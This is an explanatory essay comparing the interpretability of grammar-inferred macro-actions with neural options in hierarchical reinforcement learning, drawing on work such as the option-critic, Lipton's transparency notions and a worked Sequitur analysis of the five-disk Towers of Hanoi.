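# Are grammar-based hierarchies in reinforcement learning easier to interpret than options learned by neural networks?

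## Temporal abstraction, options and grammars

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives the agent reusable sub-routines, so that it can decide to cross a room instead of deciding on every step. Some researchers derive these sub-routines by inferring a grammar, much like the grammars linguists write for sentences, from a record of what an agent did. Others train neural networks that learn the sub-routines. Advocates of grammars maintain that people can read grammar-based sub-routines more easily than those learned by neural networks, but this claim is disputed.

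*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) works through a textbook example that contains all the basic parts of a reinforcement learning problem. An agent moves around a grid four cells wide and three high, with a wall filling one cell. The state is whichever of the eleven open cells the agent is in. Its four actions are up, right, down and left, and a move into the wall or off the edge leaves it where it was. Entering the top-right cell gives a reward of +1, entering the cell just below it gives −1, and either one ends the episode. Every other move gives 0. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner with none of this information.

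A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. On this grid, a policy is a set of nine arrows, one for each cell where the agent still has a choice. Going up, up, right, right, right leads from the start to the +1, but the policy must also cover cells off that route, such as the bottom-right corner, where going up would be a mistake. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. In Abel's example γ is 0.99, so each step of delay reduces a reward by one per cent.

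Anyone can read nine arrows, but larger problems can't be drawn this way. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained agents on Atari video games, where the state was the last four screen images and the agent chose from 18 actions. Nobody can draw an arrow for every possible screen, so a neural network computes the action, and the policy is stored as numerical weights instead of arrows.

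### Decisions that last several steps

People plan at several time scales. A traveller first decides whether to make a trip, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to call a taxi, and finally contracts the muscles that lift the telephone. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) give this example in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, and they wanted artificial agents to have the same range of time scales. A temporal abstraction is any unit of behaviour that lasts several steps and that the agent chooses as one decision. A primitive action is a single one-step action of the environment.

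Sutton and colleagues' demonstration uses a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. A planning program calculates each cell's value by working outwards from the goal. With primitive actions, the region of correctly valued cells grew by one cell per round of computation. Sutton and colleagues then supplied eight ready-made sub-routines, two per room, each taking the agent to one of the room's exits. With the goal in a hallway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. They admitted that this was a favourable case. When they put the goal in the middle of a room, the eight sub-routines alone could never reach it, and the planner needed the primitive actions as well. They also warned that using temporal abstraction indiscriminately can increase the amount of computation.

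A hierarchy does not expand what an agent can achieve, since primitive actions alone can always express an optimal policy. Its main attraction is speed. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that a hierarchy can let an agent explore in longer steps, trace a late reward back to a few decisions instead of hundreds, plan further ahead, and carry skills from one task to another. The survey also lists interpretability, which helps the human observer rather than the agent's performance. The forces at a robot's joints mean little to a person, but "reach the stairs" followed by "descend to the first floor" is immediately clear. The survey adds that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour that is this easy to understand.

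The standard form of temporal abstraction is the option, which Sutton and colleagues defined by three parts:

- a set of states in which the option may start,
- a sub-policy, which picks the actions while the option runs,
- a stopping rule, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door. Its sub-policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and its stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. A hierarchical agent also needs a top-level policy to choose which option to run.

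Abel traces one option through the four rooms. The option can start in the bottom-left corner, and it stops in either doorway of that room. The agent moves right, up, right, right, right, up, right. It checks the stopping rule in each new cell. The rule returns "continue" six times and "stop" at the seventh cell, a doorway. The top-level policy then chooses again.

A macro-action is cruder than an option because it is a fixed sequence of primitive actions, which the agent carries out without looking at the state. The seven moves above, replayed this way, would be a macro-action. If every move worked, it would behave identically to the option from that corner. But in the rooms of Sutton and colleagues, a move goes in a wrong direction one time in three, so all seven go as intended in only about 6 per cent of attempts. After a slip, the option supplies the right move for the agent's new cell,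 whereas the macro-action continues its sequence, and the agent may spend its remaining moves pushing against a wall.

The macro-action has the advantage of brevity. Seven symbols describe it completely, while a complete description of the option has to give a move for every cell of the room. The seven symbols don't show where the agent will end up, since that depends on where it began. In *Semantic RL with Action Grammars*, Lange and Faisal (2019) chose macro-actions because an agent needs less data to infer them than full options, although they are less expressive.

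To learn with units of either kind, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, m), of the discounted reward it can expect if it starts unit m in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. Once m has finished, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, m) ← (1 − α) Q(s, m) + α ( r + γ^τ max Q(s′, m′) )

Here τ is the number of steps m took, and s′ is the state in which it ended. The reward r is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent collected during those steps. The maximum is taken over every unit m′ the agent could start in s′, and γ^τ discounts this maximum value for the τ steps m took. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

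In the same small grid, suppose the agent has the macro-action "up, up, right, right, right". Played from the start, it collects +1 on the fifth move, so r is 0.99 to the fourth power, about 0.96. The episode is then over, so the maximum is 0. With α at 0.5, the estimate for the starting cell rises from 0 to 0.48 after one run. An agent that updates one primitive action at a time would need five successful runs before the reward affected its estimate for that cell, because each run carries the reward back only one cell.

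Sutton and colleagues gave this update for options, and Lange and Faisal use it for macro-actions. In both cases the update treats the unit as a black box, using only its starting state, final state, duration and reward. The top-level policy then picks the unit with the highest Q-value in the current state. A reader can see from the Q-values how the units rank, but not why.

### Options learned from reward alone

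The hallway sub-routines came from people who knew where the hallways were. For most tasks, nobody knows in advance which sub-routines will be useful, so the agent has to discover its options. The best-known neural-network method for this is Bacon and colleagues' option-critic. The designer specifies only the number of options. The method needs no sub-goals (conditions that a stretch of behaviour should bring about), demonstrations or extra rewards.

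Training adjusts the weights of the networks by gradient descent, that is, by many small changes in whichever direction improves the result. The agent picks an option, takes an action from its sub-policy, and observes the reward and the next state. A component called the critic, which estimates the value of options and actions, corrects its estimates. The sub-policy then changes so that actions with a high estimated value become more likely. The stopping rule changes according to a quantity that Bacon and colleagues derived from the expected return:

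A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing the current option o in the new state, and V(s′) is the value of choosing again there. If A is negative, the agent would do better to choose again, so the update raises the probability of stopping. If A is positive, the update lowers that probability, and the option lasts longer. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), a paper on networks that divide their work among specialised parts, gives the same two updates and explains the second in the same way.

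The method learns useful behaviour. Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with learned options in the four rooms for 1,000 episodes and then moved the goal. The agent recovered faster than two agents limited to primitive actions. With eight options per game, it also outscored an earlier, well-known network without options in three of the four Atari games.

An option of this kind is a neural option, meaning that a neural network learns both its sub-policy and its stopping rule, with no symbolic structure imposed. Training adjusts the option only to increase expected reward, and no term in the objective favours options that a person could name or options that last. Without a corrective, the updates tend to shorten options towards single steps, which is one form of the failure known as option collapse. In the Atari agent, all eight sub-policies and their stopping rules also share a layer of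 512 artificial neurons, so no option is contained in a separate part of the network. To find out what their options did, Bacon and colleagues plotted when each one was active and which actions it favoured.

### Grammars and parse trees

A formal grammar is a set of instructions for building strings of symbols. The symbols that can appear in a finished string are called terminals, and for an agent these can be the primitive actions. The grammar also has non-terminals, which are placeholders for longer sequences, and production rules, each of which replaces a symbol with a sequence of symbols. Every derivation begins with one non-terminal, the start symbol. In a context-free grammar, the left side of each rule is a single non-terminal, so the rule can be applied regardless of the symbols around it.

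Suppose an agent crosses an open grid diagonally and its record reads right, up, right, up, right, or *rurur* for short. Two rules generate this string from the start symbol S:

S → A A r

A → r u

The first rule turns S into A A r. The second turns each A into r u, which gives r u r u r. A parse tree shows the same derivation at a glance:

```
          S
     _____|_____
    |     |     |
    A     A     r
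   / \   / \
  r   u r   u
```

The five moves at the bottom of the tree consist of a two-move unit, performed twice, and a final move. Expanding a rule into terminals gives a macro-action that an agent can use. The rule for A, for example, gives "right, up".

The grammar above is also a straight-line grammar, which Lange and Faisal define as a context-free grammar without branches or loops. Each non-terminal has only one rule and cannot lead back to itself, so the grammar generates exactly one string. If A had a second rule, A → u r, the grammar would branch and generate four different strings. A straight-line grammar is therefore a compressed record of one sequence, with no instructions for situations in which the agent should act differently.

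The same sequence can also come from different grammars. The rules S → r B B and B → u r produce the same five moves and are just as short, but their repeated unit is "up, right" instead of "right, up". The difference hardly matters for a diagonal walk, but it would if one unit corresponded to a sub-task and the other combined the end of one sub-task with the start of the next.

### What the claim compares

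The disputed claim goes back to Lange and Faisal. They wrote in their abstract that the leading hierarchical methods require people to specify sub-tasks by hand, need an inefficient phase of exploration, "or lack semantic interpretability". By this account, each method has at least one of these faults, but not necessarily all. Lange and Faisal instead treated a recorded run as a sentence, inferred an action grammar from its repeated phrases, and added the resulting macro-actions to the agent's repertoire. They wrote that the parse trees are "easy to interpret and provide semantically meaningful sub-policies".

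Some neural methods do require manual specification. Bacon and colleagues mention one, by Kulkarni and others, in which people supply descriptions of the sub-goals. The option-critic does not require this, so any criticism of it has to be about readability. Lange and Faisal do contrast their parse trees with gradient-based methods, including the option-critic, on readability. But Bacon and colleagues had already called one of their own solutions, with two options in the submarine game Seaquest, "easy to interpret", the same phrase Lange and Faisal use for a parse tree. Klissarov and colleagues also count interpretability among the option-critic's strengths. Neither Lange and Faisal nor Bacon and colleagues report asking outside readers whether they agreed.

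Part of the difficulty is that the two methods differ in several respects at once.

| | Action grammar (Lange and Faisal) | Option-critic (Bacon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Units of behaviour | Macro-actions, blind to the state | Neural options, which respond to the state |
| Rule that chooses among them | Table of Q values, or a neural network that estimates them | Q values over options, from a neural network in the Atari games |
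| How the units arise | Compression of recorded action sequences | Gradient descent on reward |

If the claim is that the units themselves are easier to interpret, the grammar may deserve little of the credit, because a fixed sequence of moves is short and explicit however it was found. Bacon and colleagues describe a method by Vezhnevets and others in which a neural network learns macro-actions without a grammar. A fair test of grammars would compare their macro-actions with those from a method like this, since a comparison with neural options changes both the type of unit and its origin.

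The grammar has a clearer advantage if the claim is about how the units arise. A reader can trace a rule to the repeated phrase in the record that produced it, whereas a neural option results from a very large number of small adjustments to shared weights. However, tracing a rule's origin does not establish its meaning. Lange and Faisal's method finds patterns in the actions alone, without reference to the states the agent passed through, and a phrase may recur for reasons unrelated to a sub-goal.

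The two methods are most alike in the rule that chooses among the units. Lange and Faisal tested their agent on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three poles, one disk at a time. Five disks have 243 possible arrangements. One of their grammars added four macro-actions to the six primitive moves, so the agent's top-level policy was a table of up to 2,430 numbers. In their other test, a grid with food, poison and moving obstacles, the policy was a neural network with two layers of 128 units. The macro-actions fit on one line, but someone who had memorised them would still need the table or the network to predict which one the agent will run next.

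## What would make a sub-goal interpretable

Lange and Faisal made two claims about their parse trees: that people can easily interpret them, and that the sub-policies in them are semantically meaningful. Either could be true without the other, since a reader may take in a small tree at a glance and still not know what any of its units is for. The word "interpretable" covers at least five properties that a unit of behaviour can have:

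- a readable form, meaning a description short enough to take in, such as a string of a few symbols or a small tree,
- a meaning, in the sense that the unit brings about a condition of the world that a person recognises,
- simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out from the description what the agent will do,
- faithfulness, the degree to which the description matches what actually drives the agent's behaviour,
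- stability, so that the same task yields the same structure when the method runs again.

### Two robots and a cup

A hypothetical one-armed household robot has a cup on a shelf two positions to the left of its gripper and one position up. The sequence "left, left, up, grip" recurs throughout the robot's records, so a grammar-based method has made it a macro-action. A second robot in the same kitchen has a neural option, which the robot's makers call "holding the cup" because the option usually ends with the robot holding the cup.

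Both descriptions are short, but the four moves fully describe the macro-action, whereas "holding the cup" leaves out everything the network does to get there. A printout of the network's weights would fill many pages.

The second robot's sub-goal, however, has a clearer meaning, because anyone can check whether it is holding a cup. The first robot's four moves aren't defined by any condition, so a reader would have to know where the cup is to guess their purpose. If somebody puts the cup in a cupboard, the first robot will still make the same four moves and close its gripper without grasping anything.

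Which unit is easier to simulate depends on what the reader wants to predict. The macro-action gives the arm's exact path, which the reader needs to predict whether it will hit a glass of water next to the cup. If the reader only needs to predict the outcome, "holding the cup" is the better description, provided it is true.

A label may correctly describe an option's past outcomes and still be unfaithful to the rule that produced them. Suppose an option labelled "grasp the cup" usually ends with the cup in the robot's gripper, but its learned stopping rule responds to pressure on the fingers. If a jar replaces the cup, the option ends with the jar in the gripper. A grammar's macro-action is faithful if the robot's controller runs that list of moves as a unit, but not if someone inferred the grammar from the records of a robot that chose each move separately. The macro-action would then summarise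 the records accurately without matching any unit in the robot.

Whether a unit reappears in new records or a new training run depends more on the method than on the unit itself. If the arm usually goes up first in next week's records, the grammar will contain "up, left, left, grip" even though the sub-task is the same. The condition "holding the cup" would still describe that sub-task, but a neural method might not find it again. A second training run, from different random weights, could produce an option that ends with the gripper open beside the cup and leaves the gripping to the next option. Even a single record can allow different units, as the two equally short grammars for *rurur* showed.

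### Kinds of transparency and ways to test for them

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, which gave such claims a "quasi-scientific character". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models by the three notions of transparency that Lipton distinguished. Lipton set reinforcement learning aside and wrote mainly about models that make single predictions, so the three notions need some adapting before they apply to an agent.

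A model is simulatable, in Lipton's sense, if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation, as when one node of a medical decision tree stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but nobody can give such a guarantee for modern deep networks.

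Decomposability comes closest to what the list above calls meaning. It would require a plain-language description of each option or macro-action in a hierarchical agent. Lipton warned against trusting such descriptions too readily. In a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, a macro-action's role can depend on what the robot did before it. "Left, left, up, grip" fetches a cup if the robot has just driven to the shelf, but might grab the curtain if it has driven to the window.

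Algorithmic transparency is the closest of the three to stability, but it is weaker because a method with exactly one solution for each set of records may still give a different solution for next week's records.

In discussing simulatability, Lipton argues that no class of model is interpretable by nature, since a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same must be true of a grammar with hundreds of production rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, uses a looser standard. It counts a policy as inherently understandable if it is "interpretable by its form", for example because it consists of rules or an equation. A policy can meet this standard and still be too large for a person to follow. Of the 54 works the survey places in this category, 20 concern hierarchical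 policies, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability.

Lipton discusses faithfulness outside the three notions, when covering post-hoc explanations, which people or programs produce after a model has learned. One of Lipton's examples is a reinforcement learning system by Krening and colleagues, in which one model chose the actions and another explained the strategy in words. Because the second model learned to imitate explanations from human players, its output could sound right and still misdescribe the agent's decisions. Labels that people attach to neural options after training carry the same risk.

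In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. This definition doesn't settle whether a particular description is interpretable. They objected that researchers mostly judged this by "you'll know it when you see it", and printing a parse tree and calling it easy to interpret relies on the same kind of judgment. They proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

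At the most demanding level of evaluation, experts use the explanation in their real work. Doctors would make diagnoses, and in the kitchen a repair technician would use the robot's macro-actions to find out why it keeps dropping cups. Success is measured by how well the experts do the work, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a comparison with explanations written by people. This level can test all five properties at once. For example, a technician with an unfaithful description will look for the fault in the wrong place.

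The middle level uses lay people and simplified tasks. In forward simulation, which tests simulatability directly, participants receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a participant might read "left, left, up, grip", see a picture of the shelf, and mark where the gripper will finish. In a counterfactual version, participants say what would need to change for the output to be different. Researchers can also ask people which of two explanations is better, but a participant can prefer a false one.

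The least demanding level of evaluation uses a formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree, instead of human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the kind of model or the quantity. They also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

Their paper also gives a reason to think grammars might help. They suggested that the difficulty of an explanation depends on its "cognitive chunks", the basic units it is built from, and that hierarchies may limit how much a person has to process at one time. An explanation can define a new unit from raw ones and then use it, as a production rule does. But they also asked whether the chunks are raw features or features that mean something to the reader, and a rule made only of arm movements does less well by that standard. These were all hypotheses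 for experiments to test.

### Why a name does not supply a meaning

A programmer can make the macro-action look meaningful just by renaming its rule's symbol from, say, A to HOLD-CUP. The rule still expands to "left, left, up, grip", and the robot behaves exactly as before.

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, ridiculed AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names he called "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in a summary of the paper, explains that these names express what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needed to be proved. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's remedy, to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still believe that it implemented some part of understanding. Mitchell found the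 same habit in the names of benchmarks, where a test named after reading comprehension may examine only a narrow version of it.

The same test works for both robots. An experimenter could replace each unit's label with a code such as G0034, show people recordings of the unit in many situations, including some where the cup is missing or replaced by a jar, and ask what the unit does. If people can answer "it picks up the cup" without seeing the original label, they are getting the meaning from the behaviour rather than from the label.

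In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) raised the deeper question of how the symbols in a computer could be about anything if the computer connects them to one another only by their shapes. His example is a person who speaks no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown symbols, so the person never learns what any of them means.

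This objection partly applies to an action grammar. Its symbols expand into other symbols, S into A and A into "left" and "grip", but the chain ends there, because "grip" closes a real gripper. When the terminals are all primitive actions, though, the grammar has no symbol for a condition of the world, so it can't express "holding the cup" however long its rules become. Somebody has to connect the macro-action to such conditions, either by inspecting the states in which it runs or by including conditions among the terminals.

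Harnad's demand is stricter than interpretability requires, though. He wanted symbols whose meaning was intrinsic to the system, instead of "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", but parasitic meaning is enough for a person reading a grammar. If HOLD-CUP reliably coincides with a cup being in the gripper, the reader has learned something true and useful, whether or not the robot understands anything. The reader needs only for someone to have checked that the name matches the condition.

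The objection doesn't favour neural options either. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI. But a neural option comes without any names, so its readers face the same task of connecting a unit to a condition. Harnad proposed combining the two approaches. Learned detectors would pick out the features that distinguish, say, horses from other things, each detector's output would get a name, and symbolic descriptions would combine the names. He considered neural networks a natural candidate for the detectors. In the kitchen, a network would recognise when the cup is in the gripper, and its positive answer would be named "holding the cup". The name would then have a meaning that people could test, but it would depend on a network that they can't read.

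Harnad also gave an example that shows how an accurate description can fail to be faithful. One can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the thermostat does not contain that rule explicitly. Harnad credits Wittgenstein with the distinction between following a rule and behaving in accordance with it. If someone infers a grammar from the records of a robot without macro-actions, the grammar describes behaviour in accordance with a rule. Once the robot has a macro-action for that rule and selects it as one decision, it follows the rule in something closer to Harnad's sense.

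### Measures that need no human readers

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers often rely on proxies, the simplest of which is to count rules or the nodes of a decision tree. A low count is taken as a sign of a readable form, but for grammars the number of rules is a poor measure even of readability. The grammar S → A A r, A → r u has two rules, while S → r u r u r has one. The second scores better by rule count, although it merely copies out the record and has no units. Counting symbols doesn't separate the two grammars, since each has five on its right-hand sides. Neither count measures stability, because two runs of a method could each produce twelve rules and have none in common.

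For a policy in the form of a decision tree, the length of the path from the top to a decision can be more informative than the size of the whole. Suppose the first robot's top-level policy asks up to three questions:

1. Is the cup in the gripper? If so, carry it to the sink.
2. If not, is the robot at the shelf? If so, run "left, left, up, grip".
3. If not, is the kitchen door open? If so, drive to the shelf, and otherwise open the door.

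If half of all decisions end at question 1, 30% at question 2 and the rest at question 3, the average path length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 questions. The difference between path length and tree size hardly matters in a small tree, but a full tree ten levels deep has 1,023 questions, and each decision uses only ten of them. Lipton suggested for this reason that simulatability may come in two types, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single output. Average path length measures the second type. It is useful to someone explaining one action, who needs only the ten questions on that path, but anyone who has to approve the robot for sale may have to read all 1,023.

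Path length can't be used to compare a tree with a neural network, because a network has no direct equivalent. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measures that could. They distilled neural networks that already played well, training simpler policies to imitate them. In the more successful variants, the simple policy acted in the environment, the expert network supplied the action it would have taken in each state, and the simple policy trained again on all the examples collected so far. The simpler policies, around 40,000 of them, were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks. The tasks ranged from balancing a pole to simulated robots and Atari games.

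Kohler and colleagues then translated the students into plain Python, which they call unfolding. Normally, a single command such as "predict" runs a policy, and the operations are hidden in optimised library code. The unfolded program lists every operation in sequence. For a car that has to get out of a valley, a linear policy becomes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, followed by comparisons to find the largest. They then timed how long each program took to choose an action and measured its size in bytes. Time is a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and size for the effort of reading the entire policy. These correspond to Lipton's two types of simulatability. Size also measures readable form.

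Unfolding was necessary because, without it, policies of the same class scored nearly the same even when one had many times the parameters of another. After unfolding, trees did better than neural networks on time, but networks could do better on size when both had similar numbers of parameters. No class offered the best compromise between simplicity and reward on every task. A small network was the best compromise for landing a spacecraft, and a tree was best for Pong. None of the students solved Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe the state.

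The support for these measures is mixed. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier user studies in which people found trees easier than formulas and networks, and the time measure agrees with those studies. The size measure sometimes disagrees, and for that they cite Lipton's view that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. Because they could cite a source for either result, very few results could have counted against the method. Lipton's view also rests on argument rather than experiment, so the evidence from human readers supports only the time measure, and only indirectly. Kohler and colleagues also found that computers could formally verify properties of the simpler networks much faster, which is useful but doesn't show that people find those networks easier to read.

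Neither measure takes meaning into account. "Left, left, up, grip" and "grip, up, left, left" contain the same words and would take the same time to run, but the second closes the gripper before it reaches the cup. Distillation also affects faithfulness, because the student's program accurately describes what the robot does only if the student replaces the network. Otherwise the student only imitates the network, and on the simulated robots and the Atari games, even the best training method left students, on average, well short of the experts' rewards.

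Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that a program's size is hard to define when it has loops whose length depends on the state. A programmer would naturally write an option as such a loop, which repeats the sub-policy until the stopping rule ends it. Macro-actions don't have this problem, so the measure of program size needs more work before it can be used to compare them fairly with options.

An earlier proposal let a language model stand in for the human reader. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 in three roles. An explainer received a program and described it in ordinary language, under instructions to avoid jargon and not to go line by line. A verifier checked for programming terms and asked for another explanation if it found any. A reconstructor, which saw the explanation but not the program,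 tried to write the program again. Bashir and colleagues made five attempts at each reconstruction, kept the best, and averaged over n programs:

score = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′)

Here π is the original program, π′ is the reconstruction, and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1.

To validate the score, Bashir and colleagues tested it on programs that were deliberately hard to read. GPT-4 reconstructed all ten of their ordinary programs for tasks such as sorting and computing factorials, but none of the obfuscated programs for the same tasks, which were winning entries in a contest for unreadable code. The researchers also added lines that had no effect on behaviour to 20 computer-written policies for a strategy game. The share of situations in which the original and the reconstruction chose the same actions fell from 0.945 to 0.866 with ten useless lines, and to 0.732 with 23. At 23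 lines, the reconstruction was no closer to the original than another policy picked at random from the same 20, which matched it at a rate of 0.733. The explanation still helped, since programs that GPT-4 wrote without one resembled the originals even less.

The score measures a form of simulatability, with a machine as the reader. The description doesn't have to convey a meaning, since "it moves left twice, then up, and closes its gripper" would probably be enough to reconstruct the macro-action without mentioning a cup. The score is also a weak test of faithfulness to a program's structure. In one of Bashir and colleagues' examples, the reconstruction placed an instruction in a different loop and still behaved identically.

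Bashir and colleagues assumed that obfuscated code is harder for people to understand, and they called user studies the gold standard. They also warned that a language model may know more or less about a game than its human players. Kohler and colleagues later objected to the cost of querying language models in large experiments and measured time and size instead. The score also depends on which model reads the program. A model stronger than GPT-4 might recover programs that GPT-4 could not, and their scores would rise without the programs becoming any clearer to people.

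## The case for grammars

Advocates of grammars point out that skilled behaviour repeats itself. Someone who makes tea and later makes coffee, for example, fills the kettle both times. If an agent has useful sub-routines, they should therefore recur in the record of its actions. A program that searches for a short description of that record should find them, because the shortest way to describe a repeated sequence of actions is to define it once and refer back to it. The result is a finite list of sequences, arranged in a tree that a person can inspect. The tree should look familiar, since people seem to understand one another's actions as sequences made of shorter sequences.

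Lange and Faisal state the first step as an explicit assumption, that a grammar underlies the agent's behaviour and depends on its policy and environment. Compression then needs no rewards or labels, and a single run can be enough. Lange's master's thesis on the same method, *Action Grammars* (2018), contrasts this with methods that search for bottlenecks, states such as doorways that successful runs tend to pass through. An agent needs a lot of experience before it can tell a bottleneck from an ordinary state.

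The assumption doesn't hold everywhere. Lange tried the method on several standard test problems and concluded that it fails when the environment has no hierarchical structure.

The last step, about people, rests on linguistics and neuroscience. Lange traces the idea that speech and goal-driven behaviour share a grammatical structure to Lashley in 1951, and cites studies that link Broca's area, a brain region best known for language, to goal-directed action. Christodoulou, Lange and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Structured Hierarchical Grammar Representations of Actions*, conclude from such evidence only that hierarchical structures of action "may" be more understandable to humans.

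Part of this evidence concerns a richer kind of grammar than the one Lange and Faisal use. They took the term "action grammar" from Pastra and Aloimonos, whose grammar, as Lange describes it, also includes tools, the objects that actions affect, and the overall goal. In that grammar, a tree for opening a door has branches for the key and the door, while Lange and Faisal's trees contain only actions. Pastra and Aloimonos also leave out sub-goals, because they think the final goal already shapes the first movement. So even if people do divide actions into a tree, compression may find a different one.

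### How Sequitur builds a grammar

The algorithm that Lange and Faisal mainly use is called Sequitur. Nevill-Manning and Witten (1997), in *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*, designed it to go through a sequence one symbol at a time while maintaining two constraints:

- no pair of adjacent symbols appears more than once in the grammar,
- every rule has at least two uses.

When a new symbol completes a pair that already exists elsewhere, Sequitur makes a rule for the pair and replaces both occurrences with the rule's symbol. If a rule for exactly that pair already exists, Sequitur reuses it. When a rule has only one use left, Sequitur deletes the rule and puts its contents where its symbol stood. Longer rules form when a rule for two symbols becomes part of a rule for three, loses its other uses and is deleted.

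The running time grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence, and the 1997 version processed 50,000 symbols per second. Nevill-Manning and Witten applied the algorithm to sequences including the Bible in three languages. It found every word in the first verse of the German text. In English it split "beginning" into "begin" and "ning", which they describe as a root and a suffix, though the English suffix is "ing". They concluded from examples, without testing readers, that such hierarchies help people understand a sequence. They also noted that two different grammars can satisfy both constraints for the same sequence, and they accepted either.

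The standard example for agents is the Towers of Hanoi. The stack of disks starts on pole A and has to end up on pole C, with pole B as a spare, and a larger disk may never go on a smaller one. Six letters cover all possible moves: a is A to B, b is A to C, c is B to A, d is B to C, e is C to A, and f is C to B. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which makes 31 for five disks:

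```
bafbcdbafecfbafbcdbcfecdbafbcdb
```

Sequitur compresses this record as follows, with the rule names that Christodoulou and colleagues use:

| After move | Record so far | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | b a f b c d | none |
| 9 | I b c d I | I → b a f |
| 18 | J I e c f J | I → b a f, J → I b c d |
| 20 | J I e c f J G | I → b a f, G → b c, J → I G d |
| 31 | J I H f J G f H d J b | I → b a f, G → b c, H → e c, J → I G d |

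At move 8 the pair "b a" occurs for the second time, and one move later the repeated phrase has grown to "b a f", which becomes rule I. At moves 16 to 18 the phrase "b c d" follows I again, as it did at the start, so Sequitur makes rule J. When "b c" turns up by itself at move 20, it gets its own rule, G, and J then uses that rule as well. The whole record shrinks from 31 symbols to 11:

```
bafbcd  baf  ec  f  bafbcd  bc  f  ec  d  bafbcd  b
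  J      I   H   f    J     G   f  H   d    J     b
```

The four rules contain another ten symbols, so the complete grammar has 21. Expanding the rules gives four macro-actions, of which J is the longest:

```
          J
     _____|_____
    |     |     |
    I     G     d
   /|\   / \
  b a f b   c
```

This is a good example of what advocates mean by a readable structure, since the whole grammar fits on a few lines.

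### What the longest rule does

Lange and Faisal say that this rule, bafbcd, "captures the recursive nature learned by the grammar". In the well-known recursive solution, a player moves n disks to the target pole by moving the top n − 1 to the spare pole, then the largest disk to the target, and then the n − 1 disks on top of it. They interpret baf as moving two disks to the spare pole, and bc as moving a third disk to the target pole and one disk back to the source. They don't comment on the final d.

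Anyone can check this reading by playing the 31 moves with five coins of different sizes. The table below lists each stack from bottom to top, and disk 1 is the smallest.

| Use of J | Poles A, B, C before | Poles A, B, C after | Largest disk moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 1–6 | 54321, empty, empty | 541, empty, 32 | 3 |
| Moves 13–18 | 521, 43, empty | 1, 43, 52 | 5 |
| Moves 25–30 | 321, empty, 54 | 1, empty, 5432 | 3 |

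The reading is accurate for the first use. Disks 1 and 2 go to the spare pole, disk 3 goes to the target, and disk 1 returns to the source. The final d then puts disk 2 on disk 3, but disk 1 is still on pole A. Moving all three disks takes seven moves, bafbcdb, and the rule stops after six.

The missing move is in the next unit, I (baf), which the agent performs outside J at moves 7 to 9. The b completes the three-disk tower by putting disk 1 on top of disks 2 and 3. The a moves disk 4 to the spare pole, and the f starts taking the tower apart again. Inside J, the same three letters move the two smallest disks, but here they cover the end of one sub-task, all of a second and the start of a third.

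Sequitur misses the seventh move because of the order in which it works. At move 19, b follows J for the second time, so a person looking at the raw letters would extend the rule. But Sequitur has already put the earlier b inside I, so the compressed record contains the pair "J I", which doesn't match the new pair "J b".

The second use of J raises a different problem. The recursion divides the solution into three parts: moves 1 to 15 take four disks to the spare pole, move 16 takes disk 5 to the target, and moves 17 to 31 put the four disks on top of it. This use of J covers moves 13 to 18, so it combines the last three moves of the first part, all of the second, and the first two moves of the third. A person explaining the solution would probably not treat those six moves as one step.

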